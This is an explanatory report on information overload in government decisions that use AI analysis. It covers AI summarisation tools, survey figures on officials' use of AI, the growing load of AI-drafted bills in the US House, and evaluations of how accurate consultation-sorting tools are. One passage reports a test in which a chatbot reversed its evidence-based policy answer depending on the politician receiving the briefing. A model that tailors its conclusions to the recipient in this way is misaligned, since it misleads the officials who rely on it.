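# Information overload and time pressure in government decisions that use AI analysis

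## Overload, time pressure and AI analysis in government work

Information overload occurs when more relevant material arrives than a person or office can process in the time available, so that decisions get worse or material goes unread. A committee member who receives 900 pages of evidence on Monday for a vote on Wednesday, and reads only the first 40, is overloaded. Time pressure occurs when a deadline gives a decision-maker less time than they need to examine the matter properly. A minister with one hour to sign an emergency order is under time pressure even if the file is short, because checking its facts would take a day.

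Governments have always faced information overload and time pressure. Since about 2023, officials have been able to hand much of the reading to a large language model, an AI system trained on text that can summarise, draft and answer questions. With ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which all run on such models, an official can paste in a 200-page impact assessment and get a page of key points within a minute. That page is an example of AI analysis, which means any summary, assessment, forecast or recommendation that an AI system produces for a decision-maker. The same models also make it easier to write the long submissions that officials then have to read.

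### From material to decision

Most government decisions pass through five steps: material arrives, someone selects from it, someone condenses the selection, someone advises, and an official or a legislature decides. Sometimes a court or an auditor later reviews the decision. The table covers two cases. One is Germany's "active pension" bill, which lets people who work past pension age earn up to €2,000 a month free of income tax. The other is a hypothetical but ordinary US Environmental Protection Agency rule limiting a chemical in drinking water.

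| Step | The bill | The agency rule |
|---|---|---|
| Material arrives | Pension insurers, employers, unions and statisticians send figures and position papers | Water utilities, chemical firms, health groups and residents file comments; researchers send studies |
| Someone selects | Ministry officials pick the estimates and submissions that matter | Staff sort the comments and set duplicates aside |
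| Someone condenses | Officials write a note for the minister; committee staff write one for members | Staff write a digest of the comments and the science |
| Someone advises | Officials and party experts recommend a version of the text | Scientists, economists and lawyers recommend a number for the limit |
| Someone decides | The cabinet adopts the draft; parliament amends it and votes | The head of the agency signs the final rule |
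| Possible review | The Constitutional Court, if someone brings a case | A federal court, which can strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important comment |

Real cases are messier than this. Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, points out that the stages of policymaking in general overlap, run in parallel and repeat. But the order matters because every step before the decision discards material, and the person at the end sees only what is left. A minister can check a sentence in a note against its source, but will find it much harder to notice that the note leaves out something it should include.

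The available time is also spread unevenly. Comments may come in for months, and the final text may go to a vote the day after its last amendment. Some of that haste is avoidable, but some is justified because delay can also do harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments that regulate AI: acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves the public exposed to harm. Officials face a similar dilemma in an epidemic or a bank run.

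### Simon on attention

Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, wrote in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (Conversable Economist, *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Reading uses up attention, and longer documents don't give readers more of it.

Simon's essay, excerpted in Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (2018), argues that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. Simon told friends to work out what their newspaper really cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. They were alarmed but kept their subscriptions. The problem is worse in a legislature, where a trade association writes a sixty-page submission once and forty members' offices each spend staff hours reading it or deciding not to.

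Simon's essay also argues that a new machine or office eases the information load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it gives out. A language model that condenses 400 submissions into four pages easily meets this condition. But if the same model also helps another 400 groups send submissions, it could overall give out more information than it takes in.

Scholars of organisations have since built on this. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations* lists control systems, communication, governance and incentives among the things that steer attention inside an organisation. A ministry's briefing template also steers attention, as does the chatbot that now fills it in.

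### Where AI enters the path

AI has reached every step before the decision itself, though not to the same depth.

Residents propose far more policies on Madrid city council's platform, Decide Madrid, than anyone can read. Medaglia reports that language software there grouped the participants and clustered and summarised their proposals, which eased the overload. Medaglia also warns that such tools may give too much weight to the people most comfortable online. Parliaments have a similar difficulty with amendments. Both chambers in France use AI to sort and classify them, and the Italian Senate has a program, GEM, that helps manage, analyse and partly process them, according to COSAC (2026), the conference of EU-affairs committees from the parliaments of the European Union.

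Language models are most naturally suited to condensing text, and governments have built tools for it. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes Redbox in the United Kingdom, GovGPT in Switzerland, F13 in the German state of Baden-Württemberg and LLMoin in Hamburg. These tools summarise documents and do research much like commercial chatbots, but with better data protection and functions such as formatting information as a cabinet note. Such tools come and go quickly. In summer 2025 Redbox had over 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week, but by October the British government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot Chat had become free to many departments. Some governments have since tested how accurate such summaries are.

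There is less evidence about the use of AI for advice. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, has described trying an AI tool, which he did not name, on the active pension bill and called it "astonishing what the AI offered, even down to specific wording". Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts and get further ideas. When AlgorithmWatch, a German and Swiss advocacy group, filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had used no AI chatbots in his role as minister. His statement and the ministry's may both be true if official use is defined narrowly, but that definition would also leave much ministerial thinking out of any public record.

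AlgorithmWatch also ran a small test in which its researchers wrote the kind of prompt an official might write and changed only details such as the name of the politician receiving the briefing. In one example, switching from a centre-left politician to a centre-right one reversed the model's answer on which policy the evidence most strongly supports, even though the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. Other prompts produced no such reversal, and in some cases the chatbot pointed out that it was being asked to support a particular view. The test shows that the problem can occur, but not how often. Still, training material for officials often recommends adding this sort of context to a prompt.

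No government in these examples lets a machine make the final decision. The closest to a suspected case is the tariffs that the US administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced the tariff rates, then found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix a trade deficit. AlgorithmWatch itself calls the link unprovable, and it is probably best treated as an anecdote.

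People who make the final decision using AI analysis can err in two opposite ways. Automation bias means following an automated system's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Medaglia mentions an AI tool for searching the European Parliament's archives that misidentified the first president of the European Commission. A speechwriter who copied that name with the correct list open on the desk would show this bias. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an automated system's advice when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. An example is a budget official who sees a forecasting model miss once and then prefers a colleague's guesses, despite the model's better record. A remedy for one error can easily worsen the other. For example, a warning label that makes officials distrust a bad summary may also make them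 distrust a good one.

### How many officials use it

The most direct figures on senior people come from a survey by Penta Group, a consultancy, of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reported the results in April 2026. AI informs the views of 27% of respondents on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Six in ten use AI at least once a day. The most common tasks were background research (42%), writing and editing statements, memos and reports (40%) and brainstorming (34%). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% to 57%), and 13% of Democrats avoided it altogether in their daily work, compared with 5% of Republicans.

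Most respondents are people who select, condense and advise. Congress has 535 voting members, who would make up only about a quarter of the sample even if all of them had answered. Axios gives no response rate. The 27% counts only people who notice AI's influence. A senator who reads a memo that an aide drafted with ChatGPT has taken in AI analysis but could honestly answer that AI played no part. AI's reach is probably wider than the 27% suggests, since 40% of respondents use AI for writing and editing.

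Surveys of the wider public workforce also show AI use growing, though it is lower than in Penta's sample. Gallup found that 43% of US public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 17% in mid-2023, and that 21% used it daily or several times a week, as Smart Cities Dive reports. Many public employees do not read and write policy papers for a living, which may explain much of the gap. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had sped up but use was still concentrated in a handful of large agencies. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, gives the highest figure and also found that public servants were sceptical about how well their governments deploy AI.

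By February 2026, COSAC had received 36 replies about AI use from parliaments and chambers in the European Union. Seventeen used external or commercial AI tools, 12 had built at least one of their own, and five had no plans for any. The most common purpose was drafting or summarising documents, reported by 18 chambers, while only five used AI to analyse legislative proposals. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world body of national parliaments, reports much wider use. Preliminary data in its *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) show that 88% of parliaments use AI.

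Neither count includes staff and members using AI tools that their institution never approved, which officials at an IPU meeting in Rome in May 2026 called shadow AI. Several parliaments there said that offering a decent supported tool worked better than a ban.

### Decisions of 2026

Institutions spent the year deciding which AI tools to allow. Chen (2026), in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*, reports that in March the US Senate's Sergeant at Arms, who runs the chamber's computer systems, approved ChatGPT Enterprise, Google's Gemini Chat and Microsoft's Copilot Chat for official work. Senate policy bars agentic tools, which carry out several steps on their own, if they can open internal drives or email. McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools*, notes that these systems are at the centre of the debate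 over AI safety. Under this rule, a chatbot in a Senate office can read only the internal files that a staff member gives it, so of the five steps, a person still does the selection and the chatbot does the condensing.

*European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that the Parliament's platform, the EPGenAI Hub, would give members approved access to models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral. The headline of another report that day, *'Parliament has not been immune to AI slop'* (Collins, 2026), suggests that one reason for the platform was concern about "slop", a common word for careless machine-made text.

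By November the tone was more cautious. Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, told members not to rely on AI when drafting laws, and the Parliament was preparing new rules on its use (Stanciuc, 2026, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*). Metsola accepted that AI can help to draft amendments but insisted that members stay personally responsible for every legislative decision (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*). On 12 November members passed a resolution that welcomes AI as a support for lawmaking and rejects purely automated political decisions. The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions (The Brussels Times, 2026, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*).

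Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires a colour-coded declaration of AI involvement on every institutional document, and nobody may cite a fully automated document as an official source, even if its content is sound (Rey, 2026, *From Shadow to Institutional AI*). Mauritius wrote its governance rules before building a portal that answers questions using the parliament's own records. Most parliaments have not taken such steps. According to the IPU's full survey of 118 chambers in 89 countries, accountability for AI "remains largely unaddressed" (Rey, 2026, *Governance, Data, Technology*).

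### Relief, or a load that nobody sees

Some people who study and run these institutions expect AI to relieve overload, while others expect the opposite. Bromo, Gambacciani and Pinto write in *Call for Papers on Artificial Intelligence in Parliament* that AI may increase a parliament's capacity for analysis and narrow the resource gap between parliaments and governments. That gap matters because a ministry can put hundreds of officials on a bill that a backbencher has to examine with two assistants. Of the 33 chambers that told COSAC about benefits, 24 reported saving time in drafting or research.

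AI could instead hide the overload or make it worse. A smooth two-page summary may leave readers feeling informed without having read the awkward findings in the original. If AI makes text easier to produce, legislatures may also face more submissions, more amendments and more AI-drafted bills, which some legislators have already produced. In its reply to COSAC, the Italian Senate named procedural obstruction as a possible misuse of AI. Bromo and colleagues add that AI may make it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision. Accuracy was the most common worry, chosen by 26 of the 33 chambers that answered COSAC's question about risks.

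Both expectations can come true, at different steps or for different people. The German Bundestag's list of benefits includes both a lower mental load and more output, and one office's output is generally another office's reading. Adoption figures can't show which expectation has come true, because an hour an aide saves on a memo counts as a gain in every survey above, even if the memo left out an objection that would have changed the vote.

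## How much material reaches decision-makers, and what AI adds

Whether AI adds to information overload depends on who has to read what it helps write and how well they were coping before.

### When more information makes decisions worse

A common claim in research on information overload is that the quality of decisions follows an upside-down U as the amount of information grows. The first facts help a lot because they rule out bad options. Later ones help less, and past some point readers start to skim, lose track of what matters and decide worse than they would have with less material. An official choosing between two flood barriers should do better with ten pages on costs and river levels than with nothing, but may do worse with a thousand pages than with ten. Researchers have been able to look for this pattern in many settings. *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*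 (Eppler, 2003) draws on organisation science, accounting, marketing and information systems.

The downward half of the curve has decent support, at least in accounting experiments, where participants typically judge a company from a set of financial figures. *Information overload research in accounting* (Hartmann and Weißenberger, 2023) reviewed these studies and found that as the load rose, participants used a smaller share of the information, agreed less with one another and judged less consistently. Their confidence also became a worse guide to their accuracy, though most studies found no significant link between the load and how confident people felt. An overloaded official may therefore feel as sure as ever and see no reason to ask for help.

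The exact shape of the relationship is less certain. An experiment that compares a small file with a large one can show that the large file did harm, but finding a peak takes at least three sizes. The peak probably also varies with the reader and the time available. Hartmann and Weißenberger found that experience improved accuracy and that extra time tended to improve it too, so a fixed number of pages at which a minister becomes overloaded is unlikely. Experimenters also give every participant the same tidy figures, while legislators can ignore most of what arrives, so the effect on them depends a lot on how they choose what to ignore.

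### How politicians choose what to read

The best-known research on political attention, by the American political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, is about institutions. They infer what a government noticed from what it then did. Work in this tradition has found that political attention is "irregular and spiked", as Sevenans, Walgrave and Epping put it in *What draws political elites' attention and why*. The usual explanation is disproportionate information processing, in which institutions ignore a problem while the evidence builds up, then give it a great deal of attention at once. For example, inspectors might report cracks in bridges for ten years without result, until one bridge collapses and a legislature holds six hearings in a month.

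Scholars long asserted this explanation more than they tested it. *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (2017) compared US news coverage with congressional hearings between 1996 and 2006 and reported that the two were not proportional. If submissions work like news coverage, which is a guess, doubling the number sent to a committee will not double the attention an issue gets.

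*Surviving Information Overload* (Walgrave and Dejaeghere, 2016) examines how individual politicians handle the volume of information they receive. In 2013, one of the two researchers interviewed all seven Flemish party leaders in Belgium, four senior ministers and three junior ministers for about an hour each. The politicians described overload as a central feature of the job. One minister complained that "there is proof for everything out there", with credible sources on both sides of any question.

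The politicians coped in three ways. Office procedures kept raw information away from them, so staff did much of the selecting. They applied rules of thumb to whatever got through. They also believed that they were mostly right about what to read and that they could easily repair a mistake. The interviewees raised these habits unprompted, so the study shows that the habits exist but not how common they are. It also did not measure whether the politicians chose well. Given the accounting results on confidence, their self-assurance is weak evidence that they did.

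A chatbot that condenses the morning's submissions becomes one of the office procedures that protect a minister from information overload. A minister who has worked with an adviser for five years has some idea of what that adviser tends to miss, but has no such experience with a new tool.

*Hierarchy position & personality predict politicians’ choice of information sources*, a study of 269 Belgian politicians, found that leaders turned to politically neutral sources, such as the civil service and scientific institutions, significantly more than backbenchers did. This may leave backbenchers more exposed than ministers when outside groups start to send more text.

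### The office that drafts House bills

The best-documented complaint that AI adds to a government workload comes from the US House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. News coverage has mixed the office's own statistics with anonymous accounts from people familiar with the office, and the two support different conclusions.

In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, Burke (2025) told the House committee that sets his office's budget that the office prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025). Members introduced 10,564 bills in that Congress, so at least 65% of those the office prepared were never introduced. The office also prepared 21,484 amendments, 46% more than in the 114th Congress. Together, that is about 380 bills and amendments a year for each of the 68 attorneys it had in 2024.

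The table combines Burke's figures with those of his predecessor, Ballou (2024). "Drafts" counts every separate draft the office prepared in the first year of each two-year Congress. The staffing columns show figures for the second year.

| Congress | Bills introduced | Drafts, first year | Attorneys | Average experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | 7,401 | 24,524 | 47 | 15.5 years |
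| 116th (2019–20) | 9,067 | 26,931 | 53 | 12.8 years |
| 117th (2021–22) | 9,709 | 29,821 | 59 | 12.3 years |
| 118th (2023–24) | 10,564 | 33,321 | 68 | 11.4 years |

The office was short of experienced attorneys. The number of attorneys rose by 45%, more than the 36% rise in drafts, but their total years of drafting experience (the number of attorneys multiplied by their average experience) rose by only about 6%. Average experience recovered to 12.1 years by April 2025, in a year when the office was bringing back four former attorneys.

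When Burke testified again in March 2026, the office had 78 attorneys and 23 support staff, according to *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026). The number of attorneys had risen 59% since the 116th Congress, but their average experience had fallen 22%, and 58% had served less than ten years. Stan also reports that the office told Congress it was preparing for work from AI.

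Most of the growth came before AI drafting. About 60% of the rise in drafts between 2017 and 2023 had happened by 2021, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, near the end of the 117th Congress. In his 2025 testimony, Burke mentioned AI only as a technology that the office was trying to understand. He offered another cause, as Roll Call's *Congressional agencies look for boost amid government downsizing* (2025) reported. Members may now want more detailed bills because the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges accepted a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

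Requests to the office rose by 72%, from 3,271 in the first 60 days of the previous Congress to 5,623 in the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025. Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’*, an article about AI, reported this as the increase for 2025. Two months of requests are weak evidence of an increase over a whole Congress, because members' offices may have sent their requests in earlier than last time.

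The claims about AI come from an article that Owen Dahlkamp published in Politico in August 2026, after interviewing eight officials who deal or have dealt with the office. Its most quoted line is that the office spends "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than drafting from scratch would take. According to Stan, this came from one person, whom Politico did not name and who had advised the office on the technology. Four congressional staffers told Politico that drafting with AI was becoming routine in the House. These people are well placed to know, and their accounts agree. The office's statistics establish a long-running overload, and the interviews make it believable that AI has started to make it worse. But nobody has published timings, or the share of incoming drafts that a model wrote, so the size of any effect is unknown.

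### Why checking takes longer than writing

Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that a chatbot may be unable to determine whether money should be provided as a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A $1,000 credit cuts a tax bill by $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction cuts it by $220 for someone who pays tax at 22%. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* reports that other drafts cited earlier statutes wrongly or defined "state" as only the fifty states, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from a federal programme.

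Anyone who looks up a wrong citation can fix it quickly. The tax credit is harder to fix because the sentence can be sound law and still not be what the member wanted, so the lawyer has to ask the member's office. Engadget adds that aides who have a chatbot write the bill don't learn the issue as deeply, so the aide who answers may not know what the member wanted either.

*AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, would question committee staff about their choices and the alternatives before writing any statutory text. In the mid-1990s, the tax committee began to require legislative language before it would debate a proposal, so a bill could be drafted before its policy was settled. Generative AI takes this further, since an aide can now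 produce forty pages of statutory text before anyone has decided what the bill is for.

Legislators and their staff also don't need anyone's permission to draft with AI. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* points out that a single legislator or assistant can do it with a chatbot, without any change in procedure. The number of people who can check drafts grows far more slowly. Burke told Congress in 2025 of a "training bottleneck": the attorneys who know a field of law well enough to draft in it must also train newcomers. Hiring therefore takes experts away from their drafts for a while.

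In 2025 Burke announced the office's first "formatting only" track, for clients who bring their own text and don't want legal review. He presented it as a way to cut delays, and it frees lawyers for clients who do want review. But it also means that a bill written by a chatbot could reach the House floor without a drafting lawyer reading it for substance, and it would look just as official as a bill that had been reviewed. Burke did not connect the track with AI in his testimony.

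Checking can also miss simple errors. In summer 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that an aide had pasted in the chatbot's entire answer. Luna said that the aide had used it only for a summary and that most staff use such tools. The amendment was one of hundreds on that bill. On the 2025 version of the bill, two years earlier, members had filed more than 1,387, by Burke's count, and the House agreed to 338. With so many amendments, it isn't surprising that a line nobody had read got into the public record.

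### An illustrative queue

A small model shows why an office can seem to keep up with its work for years and then suddenly fall behind. The numbers are invented and are not data from the Office of Legislative Counsel.

Suppose that an office can clear 100 drafts a week. Drafts arrive at random, some take longer than others, and the office handles them one at a time in order of arrival. In the simplest queue model, the average time that a draft spends in the office, including the check itself, is

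average time in weeks = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

With 80 arrivals a week, the time is 1/20 of a week, or about two hours of a 40-hour week. With 95 arrivals, it is 1/5 of a week, or a full working day. Arrivals have risen by less than a fifth, but the time has quadrupled because random arrivals come in clumps, and an office with little slack takes a long time to work off each clump.

If a fifth of the drafts come from a chatbot and take 50% longer to check, while the rest take the same time as before, the average checking time rises by 10%. Capacity then falls from 100 drafts to 100/1.1, or about 91.

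| Arrivals a week | Capacity | Average time in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 2 hours |
| 95 | 100 | 1 working day |
| 80 | 91 | just under 4 hours |
| 95 | 91 | keeps growing, as the backlog rises by about 4 drafts a week |

The formula does not apply to the last row, because the office receives more drafts than it can clear. After a year, about 200 drafts are waiting, which is more than two weeks' work. AI could cause this backlog even if the number of bills stayed the same, by making some of them slower to check.

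A real office would not let the backlog grow indefinitely. Its lawyers would put urgent bills first, work late, check less thoroughly or send more text through a formatting-only track. Unfinished bills also die when a Congress ends. An overloaded office may therefore show no growing backlog, and the damage may appear later as mistakes in the statutes.

### Comments, letters and deliberate flooding

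Members of the public have the same tools as congressional aides. Courts and tribunals, which must deal with every claim filed, may already be receiving more cases as a result. Tomlinson and Meers (2026), in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, discuss observations by the Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, and by Justice Hatcher of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears workplace disputes. The commission is adding a question about AI use to its forms. Tomlinson and Meers want better evidence on what is driving demand before such reforms go further. They also suggest that the extra cases may reflect how hard it has long been to get access to justice. If a chatbot helps a sacked cleaner write a valid claim, the tribunal has more to read, but the system is working better than before.

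The same goes for public comments on a draft rule and for letters to a member of Congress. Some of the people who send them with AI's help would otherwise have stayed silent because they write badly or work two jobs. But a letter used to take an evening to write, so it was also a rough measure of how much the sender cared. When it takes ten seconds, a senator learns less about the district from five hundred letters than before, even if a real constituent signed every one.

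AI-written letters and comments are hard to count because good ones look like letters written by people. The documented cases from 2026 mostly concern text that government offices produce. The Philadelphia Inquirer found congressional offices using AI to sort constituent mail. It also describes Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator who uses AI for constituent email and for writing legislation. Legislators there have no full-time staff. House guidance allows staff to draft replies to constituents with a chatbot but forbids them to tell it who the constituent is.

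Text can pile up in these inboxes by accident or by design. The overload is accidental when every sender means what they send. This seems true of the AI-drafted bills in Washington, because outside groups and aides want their own bills to pass and none of them gains from swamping the lawyers. In deliberate flooding, the sender uses volume to take up the readers' time or to make a few people look like thousands. Procedural obstruction, the misuse that the Italian Senate raised with COSAC, would be an example.

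If a hypothetical campaign against a drinking-water rule sends 5,000 copies of one form letter, the agency's software groups them and an official reads one. If the campaign uses a model to rewrite each letter in a different voice, with a different family story and a slightly different objection, simple duplicate detection fails. At three minutes a letter, one person would need 250 hours to read them all, which is more than six weeks of full-time work. The agency can't safely skip any of them, because any one might contain an important comment that matters in court.

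A remedy for one kind of growth may do little about the other. A disclosure form will catch an honest claimant who used a chatbot to fix the grammar, but someone sending submissions in bulk will just leave the box blank. Identity checks do more against invented senders but nothing about real ones who each send more. Caps on bills, pages or comments reduce both kinds of growth, but they also restrict people with a good reason to write.

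Bans on AI drafting are hard to enforce because AI use is hard to detect. A California lawmaker has proposed a state constitutional amendment to stop AI tools from drafting legislation, arguing that "AI is not the 4th branch of government", according to WCBE's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). People learned that Luna's office had used AI only because the aide copied too much. The House already bars AI from finalising legislation, but nobody reporters asked could name a staff member disciplined by either chamber for breaking its AI rules.

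### Whether AI sorting can absorb the extra text

AI may increase the amount of material staff receive, but it might also help them sort it. The Office of Legislative Counsel is trying this with a tool called the Comparative Print Suite, which, according to Engadget, shows staff how a proposal would change existing law. When the tool can't work out where in the statute a change belongs, it returns an error, while a general chatbot might guess. A bill with a wrong citation could then go back to its author before a lawyer spends an hour on it. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reports that the Library of Congress has also asked for an extra $5.4 million for an AI platform that would, among other things, analyse legislative data.

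When an office is near its limit, a small saving in checking time can greatly reduce delays. In the queue example where 95 drafts arrive each week and each takes 10% longer, a tool that cuts checking time by 5% would raise capacity to just under 96 drafts a week. The backlog would stop growing, but the average draft would still spend nearly a week and a half in the office. A 10% cut would reduce that average to less than one working day.

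However, a faster office may attract more requests and lose these gains. If arrivals rose to 100 a week, the average would climb back to about a week. The savings also depend on the tool being right, since a filter that wrongly sets aside a good comment as a duplicate saves time but loses information.

The larger difficulty is that software can check only the text of a draft. It can find a citation to a repealed statute, but someone has to ask the member whether they wanted a credit or a deduction. TaxProf Blog sees some hope if staff use AI for the questioning that Hussey used to do, instead of as the only step between an idea and a bill. A chatbot could ask an aide who should benefit, what happens to people just above the income limit and whether the money should reach those who owe no tax, then pass the answers to the lawyer with the draft. This would take longer for the aide, who now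 gets a finished-looking bill in a minute, and would mostly save time for other people.

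## How accurate AI summaries are, and what they leave out

Most government tests of AI tools that condense text involve sorting and counting public comments by theme. Fewer involve summaries of source documents written by large language models. The sorting tests are large and mostly encouraging. Written summaries have shown more problems in tests, partly because a summary can leave out a speaker or a caveat even when every sentence in it is correct.

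### Sorting public comments

When a British ministry consults the public, officials usually read some of the replies, draw up a list of themes and then tick the themes that each reply mentions. Policy staff work from the resulting counts. Consult, a tool from the government's Incubator for AI, proposes themes from all the replies. Officials edit the list, and a language model then ticks the themes for each reply.

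In a review of the water industry, the AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Reviewers in another consultation spent a median of 19 seconds on each response. At that pace, 22 hours would cover roughly 4,000 of the 50,000 responses, so most probably went unchecked.

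The Department for Transport developed a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) estimates that the tool cuts the cost of a medium-sized consultation (about 15,000 responses) by 50 to 70%. The department had rolled the tool out by April 2026, as Horton (2026) reported in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*.

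To measure accuracy, evaluators use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines recall (the share of the human's themes that the tool also ticked) with precision (the share of the tool's ticks that the human agrees with):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If an official ticks "cost" and "safety" for a reply and the tool ticks only "cost", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Evaluators then average the scores across all replies.

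| Test | Did reviewers see the tool's ticks first? | Tool against reviewer | Reviewer against reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult: cosmetic procedures, Scotland | Yes | 0.76 | – |
| Consult: water industry | Not stated | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult: disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Transport tool: live consultations | Yes | 0.93 | – |
| Transport tool: blind test | No | 0.75 | – |

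Showing reviewers the tool's ticks can raise its score, because a reviewer who is asked to correct ticked boxes can agree with them by doing nothing. The transport tool scored 0.93 when reviewers started from its answers and 0.75 when people had worked on their own. The two tests used different questions, so the gap doesn't measure this effect exactly, but the department also warns of anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see.

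The disability-benefits test was the largest, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) concluded that Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. However, both reviewers of a response started from Consult's ticks. Suppose each reviewer leaves 73% of Consult's answers unchanged, as in the main phase of the test, and changes the rest in their own way. Each would match Consult 73% of the time, but they would match each other only about 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73), however accurate Consult's ticks were. The two scores also come from different phases of the test, and officials gave feedback on the themes between the two phases.

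The announcement about the water review has a similar flaw. It says that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Consult had two chances of a match and the groups had one.

There is better evidence that AI can match people at tagging responses with themes. For some questions, the Department for Transport had responses that two or more researchers had tagged, and its tool generally agreed with people at least as much as they agreed with each other. Its tags are therefore probably about as reliable as a colleague's. That is a modest standard, since two reviewers in an earlier test of Consult gave a response exactly the same themes only 62% of the time.

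Mistakes on single replies matter less if the overall ranking of themes is right, and it mostly was. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first live test of Consult, in which six Scottish officials checked every reply to a consultation on treatments such as lip fillers. They left 60% of the replies unchanged, and the average theme moved by about one place or less on most questions. But on the question the evaluation uses as its example, the top two themes swapped places, so a minister who asked for the most common concern would have got a different answer after the corrections. Consult put one theme ahead by 318 replies to 277, and the officials' corrections put the other ahead by 329 to 250.

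### Themes that never reach the list

The tools are weaker at drawing up the list of themes. In the Scottish test, reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times for points the list didn't cover, while Consult used it only 47 times. Some of those 793 were reviewers' mistakes, some were simply negative replies that fitted no theme, and others were new points. Reviewers later said most of the missing themes had been on a longer list, which Consult then merged into a short one. For the benefits consultation, officials chose the themes from the long list, and reviewers marked only 4.5% of responses "None of the above".

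The transport tool found 124 of the 165 themes (75%) that people had identified in the blind test. Half of the themes it proposed matched nothing on the human lists. Those could be real points that people had overlooked, points they thought too minor to list, or inventions. The evaluation doesn't show which they are, because another language model did the matching. The department therefore has officials read a random sample of responses and correct the list, which takes one to five hours per 100 responses.

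A count of common themes is also little help to an agency that could lose in court for missing one important comment. The transport tool is meant to catch such comments by listing "golden insights", points that only a few people made but that matter for policy. Officials accepted most of these in live use, though they started from the tool's own list.

Consult is also weak at classifying replies from mass campaigns. Campaigners against the benefit changes sent replies through their own website, and in the first round Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers on these. The reviewers scored 0.48 against each other, so people found the replies hard to classify too. In a second round, with one reviewer per response, Consult scored 0.86. The evaluation doesn't explain the increase, so it would be unwise to rely on the second figure alone.

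Each tool performed about equally well across different groups of people. Consult scored 0.819 on replies from people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 on replies from those who did not. The transport department found no systematic differences by age, gender, education or disability, but its participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. They probably write more fluently than some people who answer real consultations.

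In May 2025, the UK government announced in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that officials would soon use the AI tool Consult on major consultations without reviewing every response. The results so far support using Consult this way to count common themes, provided someone still reads enough responses to notice what the list of themes leaves out.

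### Time saved with Copilot

Tests of general-purpose assistants have been less exact. From October to December 2024, 20,000 staff in twelve British government organisations used Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

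The figure of 26 minutes saved a day comes from users' own estimates. In a survey near the end of the trial, 7,115 users picked a range for the time they saved each day, and analysts took the middle of each range. People who liked the tool may have guessed high, and 82% said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it. Seventeen percent of users noticed no clear saving.

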